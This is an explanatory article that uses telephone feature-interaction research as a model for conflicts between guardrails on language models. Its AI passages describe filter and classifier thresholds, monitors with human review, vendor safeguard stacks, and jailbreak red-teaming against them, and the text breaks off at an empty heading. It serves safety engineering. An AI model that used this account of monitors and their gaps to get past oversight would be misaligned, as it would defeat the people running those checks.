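# Feature interaction in telephony as a model for conflicts between guardrails on a language model

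## What are a feature interaction and a guardrail stack?

In telephone engineering, a feature is an optional function that a company adds to a basic service, such as call forwarding on top of ordinary calling. A feature interaction occurs when the presence of one feature changes how another behaves. Some interactions are useful, and the unwanted ones are called conflicts. From the 1980s, telephone companies and universities built up a literature on classifying conflicts and detecting them before release. Developers of language models now assemble their products in a way that looks similar. They place several guardrails around one model and do much of the building and testing one component at a time. A guardrail is a component outside the model's weights that checks, changes or blocks the model's inputs or outputs.

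### Two features on one line

Suppose a telephone subscriber has both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. Call waiting lets her take a second call while she is talking. As Griffeth (1996) explains in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, the second caller hears ringing instead of the busy tone, and the subscriber hears a special tone that briefly interrupts her conversation. She can press the hook switch quickly to put the first caller on hold and connect the second. Call forwarding when busy instead sends the second call to another number, such as a colleague's.

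A telephone subscriber has call waiting, and she also has calls forwarded to a colleague when her line is busy. If a second call arrives while she is on the phone, the exchange can sound the waiting tone or forward the call, but not both. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) use this case as the first example in their survey *Feature interaction* and note that the subscriber's expectations fail either way. The Dagstuhl seminar report *Feature Interactions* (2014) describes a worse possibility, in which the system ends up in an undefined state because no specification defines whether to suspend the call or forward it.

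Each feature works as it should when it is the only one on the line, so neither has a bug in the usual sense. An engineer could test call waiting for a month on a line without call forwarding and never see the problem.

### Features as additions

In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, gives the standard picture of how such systems grow. A system description has the form B + F1 + F2 + F3 + …, where B describes the base, each F is a feature module, and the plus sign is whatever operation combines them. Features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone switches. They were popular because a company could add or change one easily, and a customer could subscribe only to those she needed.

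Separate descriptions of F1 and F2 don't determine what the plus sign means when both features apply to the same event, so the system needs a composition rule. Zave considers a family of features for handling busy lines, each with an action, a condition that enables it, and a priority. Only the enabled feature with the highest priority acts. If call waiting had the higher priority on the subscriber's line, call forwarding would stay idle in a situation where its own description says it should act.

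That is still a feature interaction, and Zave calls it "entirely intentional and desirable". Without the rule, whoever adds the higher-priority feature has to change the older feature's condition from E1 to "E1 and not E2", and somebody has to do this again for later additions. She complains that most of the literature treats every interaction as bad, when whether an interaction is good or bad often depends on what people want the system to do.

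### The formal definition

Researchers needed something more exact if a program was to search for conflicts. Du Bousquet (1999), in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking Experience Report*, adopts a definition from an earlier general framework. An interaction exists when both of these lines hold:

N ⊕ Fᵢ ⊨ Pᵢ, for every i from 1 to n

N ⊕ F₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Fₙ ⊭ P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ

N is the specification of the network with its basic service. Fᵢ is the specification of one feature, and Pᵢ is a logical formula for the requirement that feature must meet. ⊕ stands for composition, ⊨ for "satisfies", ⊭ for "does not satisfy" and ∧ for "and". In words, each feature meets its own requirement when it is added alone to the network, but the network with all the features does not meet all the requirements at once.

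For the subscriber, P₁ might be "if a second call arrives while the line is busy, the subscriber hears the waiting tone", and P₂ might be "if a second call arrives while the line is busy, it goes to the forwarding number". Each property holds when only its feature is active. If both features are active and a second call arrives while the line is busy, a system that can do only one thing with a call cannot satisfy P₁ ∧ P₂.

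Whoever applies the definition has to choose ⊕ and decide which failures count as conflicts. Du Bousquet built two versions of ⊕ for her experiments. One gave priority to one feature, while the other merged the outputs of both and produced an "undefined" message whenever they differed. The same pair of features can therefore fail in different ways, depending on the code that joins them. Taken literally, the formula also counts Zave's deliberate priority rule as a conflict, since the lower-priority feature misses its stand-alone requirement. Someone has to decide that this is acceptable and rewrite the requirement, Pᵢ. But components that learn their behaviour from examples may have no Pᵢ to rewrite.

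### How the problem grew

The two features on the subscriber's line reached Atlanta households at different times. Antón and Potts (2000), in *Functional Paleontology*, tabulated what the introductory pages of the Atlanta telephone directories offered households from 1950 to 1999. New features came in bursts. Call waiting arrived in 1980, along with general call forwarding, three-way calling and speed calling. Call forwarding when busy became a separate feature only in a later burst, which also brought caller identification.

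According to Calder and colleagues, different people added features at various stages of a system's life and tested them in isolation or with one particular service. For a while, engineers could work out the interactions by hand. A Bell Labs paper, *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), recommends going through the existing features one by one when adding a new one. Its example is automatic callback, which completes a call once a busy line comes free. A caller can use it on a busy line with call waiting only if another call is already waiting there, presumably because otherwise the line can still accept a call.

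That sort of reasoning is manageable for one pair of features, but n features make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Griffeth, at Bellcore, the research company that served the regional telephone operators, examined eight common features, including call waiting, three-way calling and the 911 emergency number. Of the 28 pairs, 20 had interactions that someone had already specified, for a total of 37 interactions. Some of these were surely intended, so 37 is not a count of failures. If larger groups matter too, eight features give 247 combinations of two or more, and the switches that Bredereke (2002) discusses in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* had hundreds of features.

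Coordinating features became harder after the breakup of AT&T in 1984, because Bellcore specified the required interactions among features that predated the breakup, while each switch manufacturer specified those on its own products. *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993) called the problem a major roadblock to introducing features quickly in a competitive market with several suppliers.

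Zave's *About Feature Interaction* dates the recognition of feature interaction as a problem to the early 1980s, whereas Dagstuhl describes a crisis in the late 1980s. Both may be right, since specialists could have known about the problem for years before it delayed enough products to count as a crisis. The field's first international workshop followed in 1992.

### One request through a guardrail stack

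A guardrail is to a language model roughly what a feature is to basic calling. It lies outside the model's weights, so a company can add or remove it without retraining the model. For example, the AI developer Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in their *System Card* (2026) as configurations of a single model with different levels of safeguards. A deployed model's guardrail stack consists of all its guardrails and the code that connects them.

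The example stack below is for an imaginary assistant that answers questions about health and medicines. Each of its five guardrails has a stand-alone promise.

| Guardrail | Acts on | Stand-alone promise |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-data redactor | The user's request | No names, birth dates or other identifying details reach the model |
| Input filter | The redacted request | Requests for help with poisoning or self-harm do not reach the model |
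| Output classifier | The draft answer | Dangerous medical advice does not reach the user |
| Source check | The draft answer and the reference texts | Every medical claim in the answer has support in the texts |
| Monitor with human review | The finished conversation | A person sees conversations that suggest misuse or danger |

A user gives her name and date of birth, writes that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The redactor replaces the name and date with placeholders. The input filter then scores the remaining text from 0 to 1 for how strongly it resembles what the filter should stop, and gives it 0.08. Orchestration code, an ordinary program that runs the guardrails in order, compares this score with its blocking threshold of 0.70 and lets the request through.

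The model receives the redacted question together with passages from medicine leaflets. It drafts an answer saying that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, so she should avoid ibuprofen and ask a pharmacist about alternatives. The output classifier scores the draft 0.15, below its threshold of 0.60. The source check uses the opposite scale, where a high score means good support, and the draft scores 0.91 against a minimum of 0.75. The orchestration code then sends the answer to the user. Later the monitor scores the whole conversation, and a high score would put it in a human reviewer's queue. The user has read the answer by then, so the monitor can affect only what happens next.

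Any of these scores can be wrong. A false block occurs when a guardrail stops an acceptable request or answer, and a miss occurs when it lets through one it should have stopped. Suppose the input filter receives 1,000 requests, 20 of which should be blocked. At a threshold of 0.70, it catches 15 of the 20 but also stops 10 harmless requests, so there are 5 misses and 10 false blocks. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 might leave 1 miss but produce 60 false blocks. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

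### Real stacks and who builds them

Anthropic made this trade with Claude Fable 5. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false blocks because it judged that a miss could be catastrophic. The blocked queries included everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. When a classifier fires, the system sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5, which answers instead. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it on new data, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 in its tests. It also reported that the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content, which is less precise than a miss rate. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training of the model and offline monitoring as its other layers. Safety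 training changes the weights, so it is not a guardrail in the sense used here.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, the "safety reasoner", classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, further classifiers check the model's internal activations while it writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the text on the user's screen pauses until a separate check confirms the harm or clears the answer. Accounts that reach certain risk levels get deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI calls the real-time part a monitor, but it functions as an input filter and an output classifier. The account review is closer to the monitor in the example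 stack.

OpenAI also reports that, on a deliberately difficult test set, the real-time system flagged 94.8% of the biology cases it should have flagged and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. It therefore missed 5.2% and 19.4%, though these rates would be different on ordinary traffic.

In the cloud business, one company often builds a stack and another operates it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells ready-made guardrails to customers who build applications on its Bedrock platform. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that the system checks the input against all the customer's chosen policies in parallel. If one of them triggers, the user gets a preset message and the application discards the model's work. Otherwise the system checks the model's response and either blocks it, masks sensitive details or passes it on. The available policies include removal of personal data and a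 "contextual grounding check", which are similar to the redactor and the source check in the example stack. The customer picks and configures the policies, while AWS builds the models underneath and updates them automatically. Customers have good reason to keep testing, as AWS recommends, because an update may change the components of a combination that worked before.

Other stacks mix suppliers within a single layer. To detect child sexual abuse material, OpenAI (2025) combines its own classifiers and human review with a classifier from the non-profit Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. OpenAI also supplies gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content under a written policy, but the developer provides the policy and decides how to use the classification, much like a telephone company that bought features from several suppliers and had to make them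 work on one switch.

A single laboratory can also separate its safeguards deliberately. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the other. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't ensure that one layer won't interfere with another.

Testing is also partly separate. The main content benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and in the card for GPT-5.6 run on the model without system-level safeguards. OpenAI also ran one set of conversations about self-harm and violence with a single safeguard added, which comes close to the telephone engineer's N ⊕ Fᵢ. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also gave outside testers an endpoint that mirrored the product, with its safeguards in place, and asked them to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get harmful help past the defences.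 Testers looking for jailbreaks could easily overlook a conflict that arises without an attack, such as a redactor removing a detail that the next guardrail depends on.

Anyone who runs a guardrail stack therefore faces a version of the subscriber's problem. They need to know whether guardrails that pass their separate tests can stop each other from working when run together, and whether the developer can find this out before release.

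## What kinds of conflict did telephone engineers find?

In 1993 Cameron and colleagues at Bellcore published a list of known conflicts as a benchmark, so that anyone with a new method for finding or preventing conflicts could check which cases it covered. A longer version followed in the proceedings of a 1994 workshop. Au and Atlee tried their own method on that version's 22 numbered examples in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (1997). They count 23 interactions because one example contains two.

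People in the telephone industry wrote the benchmark. In *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions*, Bredereke regards its examples as representative of a broad range of unwanted interactions. But the examples are prototypes, so they don't show how often each kind of conflict occurred on real switches.

### Conflicts by setting

Cameron and colleagues classified the examples in two ways, one of which was based on how many users take part, how many network components the features run on, and whether a customer's feature clashes with a function of the telephone system itself, such as billing.

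| Setting | Examples | One of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| One user, one component | 1–5 | A subscriber has call waiting and an answering feature. When a second call reaches her busy line, call waiting should sound a tone, but the answering feature should take the call. |
| One user, several components | 6–8 | A traveller uses credit-card calling to reach her voice mail. The # key starts a new call in one feature and introduces the mailbox number in the other. |
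| Several users, one component | 9–10 | Two people have registered with the same telephone, and only one has call waiting. A call for her arrives while the other person is talking. |
| Several users, several components | 11–18 | Two people who both have call waiting put each other on hold. |
| Customer feature and system feature | 19–22 | A hotel's billing program cannot tell whether anyone answered, so it charges for any call that lasts long enough. |

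Ten of the 22 examples involve more than one user, and a company that tested one subscriber's line at a time could easily miss most of them. Example 14 involves only one feature, call waiting, which both Alice and Bob have. Alice puts Bob on hold to talk to Carol. Bob then answers a call from Dave, which puts Alice on hold as well. If Bob now hangs up, his own call waiting should ring him back, because Alice is still on hold at his end. But under the rules of Alice's call waiting, Bob has left the call, and his phone should stay silent. Cameron and colleagues leave open whether Bob's phone should ring.

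Lennox and Schulzrinne's *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony* distinguishes cooperative from adversarial interactions, a division that roughly follows these settings. In a cooperative interaction, everyone involved would prefer to avoid the problem. For example, a server rings two of a user's phones at once and connects whichever answers first. If one phone forwards its calls to voice mail, voice mail answers immediately and the caller never reaches the user, who may be sitting beside the other phone. Such cases mostly involve one user and several components. In an adversarial interaction, the parties want different things and one tries to get around another's feature. Lennox and Schulzrinne expect these to be harder to resolve reliably, because people who want to defeat a feature will find ways to give it false information or bypass it.

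### Conflicts by cause

The other classification sorts conflicts into three groups by cause, because problems with the same cause may have the same solution. Bredereke lists the groups and their subdivisions in *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*.

Some conflicts occur because one feature breaks an assumption that the designer of another feature made about the network. These assumptions can concern naming, the availability of data, administrative domains, control of the call or the signalling protocol. Call screening, for example, depends on a caller reaching the number she dials, but call forwarding can connect her to a different one.

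Other conflicts come from the limits of network support. An ordinary telephone has only twelve buttons and a hook switch, so features have to share signals. Griffeth counts four meanings for a quick press of the hook switch, known as a flash: get a dial tone, add a party, switch between calls, or drop the last party added. In example 2, Alice is talking to Bob and flashes to start a three-way call. A call from Carol has just arrived, but Alice hasn't heard the waiting tone yet. Bredereke notes that giving call waiting precedence lets both features work most of the time. In this case, though, Alice gets Carol instead of the dial tone she expected.

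The third group consists of problems inherent in distributed systems, where several programs run at once on separate machines. These problems include contention for resources, race conditions and operations that another event can interrupt.

Limited telephones and networks were probably not the main cause of the conflicts, because better technology does not seem to remove most of them. Zave lists eight common causes of feature interaction and thinks that Internet telephony relieves only one, the overloading of signals. Bredereke reports that Kolberg and Magill went through the benchmark for TINA, a proposed new telecommunications architecture, and found that several of the old conflicts could still occur. Two phones could still forward calls to each other endlessly, and number display still clashed with number blocking. Bredereke attributes the remaining conflicts to violated assumptions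 or conflicting goals.

### Five mechanisms

Au and Atlee classified conflicts by what happens inside the switch, because they needed descriptions that a program could recognise. They model each end of a call as a stack, with the basic service at the bottom and the subscriber's active features above it in order of priority. An incoming message reaches the top feature first. That feature can pass the message down unchanged, alter it, or consume it so that nothing below receives it. A higher feature can also stop a lower one from moving to a new state, or force it into a different state.

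*Control modification* occurs when one feature changes the flow of control in another. A hold button is a harmless example. Replacing the receiver normally ends a call, but if the user has pressed hold, the hold feature consumes the disconnect message before it reaches the basic service.

Call waiting can prevent a caller from using automatic callback (example 13). Alice has callback, but she can activate it only after getting a busy signal. She calls Bob while he is talking to someone else. The basic service on Bob's line would normally send her a busy message, but his call waiting blocks that step and sets up the second call, so Alice hears ringing. If Bob ignores the waiting tone, she can't tell whether he is busy or out, and she can't activate callback. Au and Atlee count two interactions here. Call waiting interacts directly with the basic service on Bob's line by blocking one of its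 steps, and indirectly with Alice's callback, which never receives the busy message it depends on.

Emergency calls (example 3) show that a control modification can depend on the order in which somebody dials. Suppose Alice wants to connect a distressed friend to the 911 operator. If she calls her friend first, she can put him on hold, dial 911 and join the calls. If she calls 911 first, she can't then call her friend, because the 911 feature prevents anyone from putting the operator on hold. In a more dangerous variant that Bredereke describes, the friend gets into distress during an ordinary call, and Alice consults 911 on a second connection. She then can't switch back to ask him anything, because that would put the operator on hold.

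*Data modification* occurs when one feature alters information that another uses. In telephony, number blocking conflicts with number display in this way (example 16). Braithwaite and Atlee (1994) trace the conflict in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*. The caller's stack produces a call request that includes the caller's number. Number blocking marks this field as modified and sends the request on. At the other end, number display reads the field so that it can show the number when the phone rings. Their detection algorithm reports an interaction as soon as the marked field reaches a feature that uses it, before the person receiving the call could notice anything. Braithwaite and Atlee add that in the real network, blocking changes a permission attached to the number, not the number itself.

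Data modification can also defeat a feature by accident. In one of Zave's examples, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, and the forwarding feature replaces the caller's address with Bob's, on the grounds that Bob is responsible for that part of the call. Carol has blocked Alice, but when Alice calls Bob, the call reaches Carol because it appears to come from Bob. If Carol misses a forwarded call and later uses a call-return feature, her call goes to Bob's address, which forwards it back to her.

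*Resource contention* is the simplest of the five. Call waiting and three-way calling each need a bridge, the equipment that lets a line handle a second call, and the switch allocates only one bridge to each line. If Alice has used call waiting to accept a second call, she cannot start a three-way call. A program can detect this conflict by counting the bridges in use. Au and Atlee find both the flash problem and the bridge problem in example 2, and fixing one does not fix the other. For example, a telephone with a separate button for every function would avoid the flash problem, but its line would still have only one bridge.

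A conflict can also create *unreachable states*, which a feature or the basic service could enter before the features were combined but not afterwards. In example 17, Alice forwards her calls to Bob and Bob forwards his to Alice. A call to either of them goes back and forth, and neither phone reaches the ringing state. Real switches have rules against this. One Cisco switch limits a chain of forwards to five stations and does not allow the same number twice, according to its documentation, *Subscriber Features*.

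Protection against loops can itself cause a conflict. Area number calling lets customers dial one number for a chain such as Domino's Pizza, and the network looks up the branch for the caller's area. Call screening also has to look up the subscriber's list of forbidden numbers. Bredereke explains that a switch may allow only one query per call, to prevent infinite loops. If screening uses that query, the network cannot look up the branch, so a subscriber with screening cannot order a pizza. Au and Atlee detect this case (example 5) as an unreachable state. It could equally be called contention for a scarce resource, the single query, which suggests that the boundaries between the mechanisms depend partly on how an engineer models the switch.

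The last mechanism is *assertion violation*. An assertion is a statement that a feature relies on throughout the call, and a violation occurs when the assertions of all the features cannot be true together. Suppose Alice has originating call screening, which checks each number she dials against a list and refuses to connect the forbidden ones. Carol's number is on the list. Bob forwards his calls to Carol, and Alice calls Bob (example 12). In simplified form, screening requires that

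lconn(Alice, x) → OCS(x), for every x

Here lconn(Alice, x) means that Alice has a logical connection to x, whatever route the call takes. OCS(x) means that screening has checked x's number and allowed it. Screening checks and allows Bob's number, so OCS(Bob) holds. Forwarding then joins Alice's connection to Bob with Bob's connection to Carol, so lconn(Alice, Carol) also holds. But screening never checked Carol's number, so OCS(Carol) does not hold and the formula is false. A program can detect this without any information about why Alice's line has a screening list. Au and Atlee were still implementing this check when they published, and the rest of their tool detected 11 of the 23 interactions.

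Example 18 does not fit their scheme. It is a race between automatic callback and automatic recall, which calls back the last person who rang. Alice calls Bob while his line is busy and activates callback. When Bob hangs up, callback notifies Alice that his line is free. If Bob activates recall at the same moment, each phone calls the other and reaches a busy line. Both users can try again and get the same result. Au and Atlee cannot detect this because their model leaves out how long things take.

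Alice and Bob can give up, or one of them can wait, but a feature that retries automatically can keep failing. Zave describes one called Call ASAP, which waits until both phones are idle, then calls its subscriber and afterwards the other person. If Alice and Bob both activate it to reach each other, the two copies start at about the same time and both fail. They set their timers, retry at about the same time and fail again, although both phones are idle between attempts.

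### Screening and forwarding in both orders

The assertion violation between screening and forwarding occurs because screening checks the number before forwarding changes it. Bredereke argues that the obvious fix, letting forwarding act first, creates a new fault, and he uses two situations to show why.

In one example, parents use screening to restrict whom their child can call. The child forwards the home line to a forbidden number and then calls the home line from the same telephone. In the other, a subscriber uses screening to block all long-distance calls from her line, then later stays with a friend in a neighbouring town and forwards her calls there.

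| Order | The child calls the home number | Someone calls the subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, then forwarding | Screening allows the home number. Forwarding then connects the child to the forbidden one. | Screening has no outgoing number to check. Forwarding sends the call to the friend's house. |
| Forwarding, then screening | Forwarding substitutes the forbidden number, and screening blocks the call. | Forwarding substitutes the friend's number, and screening blocks the call as long-distance. |

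Each order handles one situation correctly and the other incorrectly. Bredereke argues that this happens because forwarding changes what "the called user" means. Before forwarding existed, a caller reached the person whose number she dialled. With forwarding she may reach someone else, so screening has to refer to either the dialled number or the person reached. He concludes that if a feature relies on the notion of a called user, engineers should define it on top of forwarding and use the extended notion.

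Bredereke's second situation is less clear than the first. If the subscriber blocked long-distance calls to keep her bill down, and the company charges her for the forwarded part of the call, she may want it blocked. He assumes she meant to restrict only calls dialled from her own telephone. A clearer definition of "called user" would let her express either wish, but an engineer could not choose the right one for her.

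The same ambiguity affects the caller. If Bob forwards his calls to Carol and Carol has blocked Alice, it is unclear whether Alice can reach Carol by calling Bob. In a case study, Bredereke distinguished between the device, the person and the role in which the person is using the telephone, which telephone features usually treat as one. He could then specify separate blocking features for devices and roles, and he distinguished two kinds of forwarding in a similar way. With these distinctions, the conflict between blocking and forwarding disappeared. However, his tool gave a warning about the two blocking features. He found that they contradicted each other and had to add another feature to resolve the contradiction.

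### Wanted interactions

The benchmark lists the interaction between number blocking and number display as a conflict, but Braithwaite and Atlee describe it as intended. Blocking exists only to stop the person being called from seeing the caller's number. Someone who pays for number display may still feel cheated when it fails to identify an anonymous caller. Engineers can use a program to find the altered field, but not to decide whose wish should prevail.

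Zave gives examples of interactions that are plainly useful. When a physician calls a patient from home, an identification feature protects the physician's privacy by showing the patient the physician's professional number instead of the home number. If the patient calls back later, the call goes through a feature that locates the physician, so the patient reaches the right person even if the physician has left home. The same mechanism caused the problem when forwarding replaced Alice's address with Bob's and Carol ended up calling herself. In both cases, a feature replaces one caller's number with another, and a later feature uses the replacement to return the call.

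According to Zave, an interaction is always bad if it makes the system's description inconsistent or violates a well-established principle that applies to the whole system. But she says telecommunications has few such principles, so the line between good and bad interactions is often subjective.

Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. Whether a call for Alice should go on to Carol depends on why they set up the forwarding. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, the call should go on to Carol's phone, because that is where Bob can currently answer. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is using his office, the call shouldn't go on to Carol, because she is Bob's secretary and has nothing to do with Alice's calls. The forwarding settings are identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the settings can get both right.

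## How did they look for conflicts before release, and how many did they find?

A program can alert an engineer that someone needs to decide whether Alice's forwarded calls should go on to Carol, but it cannot make that decision. Most research on conflicts before release aimed only to detect them. Researchers wanted tools that would take descriptions of the features, ideally before anyone had written the code, and list the combinations in which something went wrong.

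### Filtering

Analysing a pair of features closely takes a lot of work because each pair involves many cases. Alice may have both features, or she may have one and Bob the other, and either of them may be the caller. Between 1995 and 1997, European telephone companies including Deutsche Telekom, France Telecom and Telia developed a procedure for analysing feature combinations in a project called P509. Engineers first update the descriptions of the features and choose which ones to analyse. In the filtering stage, they discard combinations that look harmless on a quick check, and in the detection stage they examine the rest closely. Finally, they look for solutions to the problems they confirmed.

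P509 left the details of filtering open. Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, proposed a filter that needs only about one line per feature. The line records who triggers the feature, which connection the caller originally asked for, and which connection results. If (A, B) stands for a call from A to B, two of the lines are:

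Call forwarding, triggered by B: (A, B) → (A, C)

Call screening, triggered by A: (A, B) → (A, Treat)

"Treat" is short for treatment, a tone or recorded announcement from the network. The program swaps the users' roles in one feature in every possible way and checks each version against the other feature using six rules. In one version, screening becomes (A, C) → (A, Treat). Forwarding produces the connection (A, C), which screening blocks, so a rule flags the pair. This is the benchmark conflict in which Alice calls Bob and reaches Carol, whose number is on her screening list. Another rule flags any two features that the same person triggers from the same original connection, such as call waiting and call forwarding when busy.

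Kolberg and Magill tried the filter on 12 features, which form 66 pairs. These gave 1,026 call configurations, and the program flagged 95 of them, or just over 9%. The rule about a shared trigger accounted for 54 of the 95.

A filter is useful only if the cases it discards are harmless. Kolberg and Magill found no interactions among the 931 discarded configurations and something problematic in all 95 of the others, though some users might want the behaviour. This is a good result, but the features were well known. They also concede that three of the six rules could look tailored to two of the twelve features. The 66 pairs leave out two copies of the same feature, such as two call-waiting subscribers who put each other on hold. Call waiting and automatic callback also have identical lines in the notation because it cannot represent time.

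Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes (2005) start with a more detailed filter in *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS*. They list each feature's preconditions, triggering event and results, along with contradictions such as the same person being both busy and idle. Suppose Bob screens incoming calls and also forwards calls when his line is busy. If someone on his screening list calls while he is on the phone, one feature refuses the call and the other redirects it. The filter flags the pair because the same event leads to different results. They then generate tests for this situation and run them on an executable specification to check whether the interaction occurs.

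Gorse and colleagues warn that filtering can miss interactions too, because a short description may leave out part of a feature's behaviour. No program can detect every interaction in general, since features can be arbitrarily complex. Calder and colleagues observe that software engineers in the field had nevertheless come to prefer filtering. They take this as a sign that many researchers saw automation mainly as a way to direct a thorough manual analysis.

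### What a program can recognise as a conflict

To detect conflicts, engineers need a more exact idea of what has gone wrong. Calder and colleagues divide the formal methods into three approaches, according to what the engineer has to write down.

An engineer can check properties alone, without a model of how the switch works, by stating the requirements in logic and having a program test whether they can all be true together. For example, given P₁ and P₂ from the first section and the rule that only one thing can happen to a call, the program would report that all three cannot hold once a second call arrives.

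Other researchers describe only behaviour. They write each feature as a machine with states and transitions, combine the machines, and search for faults that are unwelcome in almost any system. In a deadlock, the features wait for each other and nothing more can happen. In a livelock, they keep acting without making progress, like the two copies of Call ASAP that retry at the same moment. Non-determinism means that one event allows several next steps and no rule selects one. Calder and colleagues think this approach may be better at finding interactions that nobody predicted, because the engineer does not have to anticipate what each feature might spoil. But a call that goes through normally to a forbidden number contains no deadlock or livelock, so a search for those faults alone would miss it.

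The remaining approach checks behaviour against properties, following the two-line definition that du Bousquet adopted. The most thorough method is model checking, in which a program explores every state the model can reach. Of the ten methods Calder and colleagues list under this approach, only one used full model checking. The others included restricted versions, simulations and random tests, usually because there were too many states to explore.

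### Composing two features

Braithwaite and Atlee show how a program can explore two features together. Each feature is a machine that stays in one state until an event moves it to another. The program treats a pair of states, one from each machine, as a single composite state. It starts with both features idle, finds the composite states that possible events lead to, and repeats this from each new state. If several events are possible, it follows one to the end and then goes back for the others. It needs to go round a loop only once, because Braithwaite and Atlee had found no feature whose behaviour depended on the number of rounds.

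In each composite state, the program tests for the mechanisms described in the last section. The table gives a much simplified version for call waiting and three-way calling. In this example, Alice has both features and is talking to Bob. Her telephone uses the flash to control both, and her line has one bridge.

| Call waiting | Three-way calling | Next event | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
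| Idle | Idle | A second call arrives, or Alice flashes | No conflict |
| Offering Alice a second call, with the bridge in use | Idle | Alice flashes | Both machines have a transition for the flash, so they compete for it. If three-way calling gets it, that feature also requests a bridge that is already in use. |
| Idle | Holding Bob while Alice dials, with the bridge in use | A second call arrives | Call waiting requests a bridge that is already in use. |

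The program finds the competition for the flash by comparing the events that the two machines accept in their current states.

The program has to search each pair of features more than once. If both features can modify outgoing and incoming calls, there are six arrangements to try. In four of them, one person has both features, and the program tries each order of priority on each type of call. In the other two, the caller has one feature and the person called has the other. If one of the features can also start a new call, Braithwaite and Atlee count eight arrangements.

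The number of composite states can also grow quickly, which researchers call state explosion. Two machines with six states each have up to 36 composite states, five have up to 7,776, and ten have up to about 60 million. Braithwaite and Atlee expected the search to stay manageable because most features have few states and often have to wait for one another, which makes many combinations impossible.

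Au and Atlee later modeled a harder case, in which Bob has three-way calling, Carol has call waiting, and the two are talking. The model had about 200 transitions with only Bob's feature and 1,000 with only Carol's, but over 5,000 with both. The model grew so much because the features hardly affect each other. Bob can start a three-way call whichever of her calls Carol is on, so the program has to check every possible order of events. Pairs that are unlikely to conflict can therefore be among the most computationally demanding to check, which is a good reason to filter them out first.

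### Results on the benchmark

Au and Atlee tried to describe 19 features from the benchmark and succeeded with 15. They attempted only one of its six basic services, ordinary calling. Their results for the benchmark's 23 interactions were as follows.

| Outcome | Interactions |
|---|---|
| The tool detected it | 11 |
| They expected to detect it after finishing the check for assertion violations | 4 |
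| They could not describe a feature or service involved | 7 |
| They could describe the features, but the model could not reveal the interaction | 1 |

The tool detected 11 of the 16 interactions that Au and Atlee could describe. These were six control modifications, three cases of unreachable states, one data modification and one resource contention. Au and Atlee hoped to detect 15, all except the race between automatic callback and automatic recall.

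The larger obstacle was describing the features. Credit-card calling, for instance, lets a traveller press # to start another call without entering the password again. Au and Atlee couldn't describe this in their notation, because a feature can move the basic service only along transitions it already has, and none leads from an active call back to collecting digits. The notation also didn't cover billing. Even the features they could describe took some work. Call forwarding needed six extra transitions to make it ignore events that should have no effect at that point.

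Au and Atlee were pleasantly surprised by the result, but they doubted that describing more of the basic services would let them detect many of the remaining interactions. Their model could not analyse data values, durations or assumptions about the behaviour of the environment. Testing a tool against a list of known conflicts can also show only what it misses, not how often it reports conflicts that don't exist.

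### The 1998 contest

The fifth international workshop on feature interactions held a detection contest. *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) describes the task, which was to use automated tools to find pairwise interactions in the requirements for a set of features. The organisers published ten features on 15 February 1998, with a deadline of 15 July. Entrants then had until 1 August to analyse two more features, along with their interactions with the original ten. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) reports six entries.

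Du Bousquet and her colleagues in Grenoble won the prize for best tool. The organisers had supplied an English description of each feature and a diagram of its permitted sequences of events. The team translated each diagram into state machines, one for each role in a call. Call forwarding needed three, for the caller, the subscriber and the person who receives the forwarded call. The team then built simulated networks of four users, each with at most two features.

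Their testing tool, Lutess, connected three programs. A generator simulated the users by choosing at random among the actions possible at each step, so nobody could hang up twice without lifting the receiver in between. The simulated network responded, and an oracle checked the response against the features' properties. For example, number display requires the subscriber's telephone to show a caller's number exactly when it starts ringing for that caller. Purely random choices wasted effort, because each of the four users would dial their own number a quarter of the time. The team could therefore give some actions higher probabilities or direct the generator to follow typical sequences.

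They tested 78 configurations, each with one or two features. Twelve features can form 78 pairs if each can also be paired with a second copy of itself. Each configuration had five to ten properties and went through about a million test cases.

The team reported 83 interactions. According to the contest committee's list of interactions it believed to exist, 14 of these were invalid and the team had missed 19 valid ones. Du Bousquet writes that three-quarters of the 83 were valid, but subtracting the 14 leaves 69, which is 83%. If each of these 69 matches a different entry on the committee's list, the list had 69 + 19 = 88 entries, and the team found 78% of them. Three-quarters is closer to 78%, so she may have meant the share of valid interactions that the tool found.

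On either reading, the winning tool missed about a fifth of the interactions among 12 features for which the organisers had supplied formal specifications.

### Badly chosen properties

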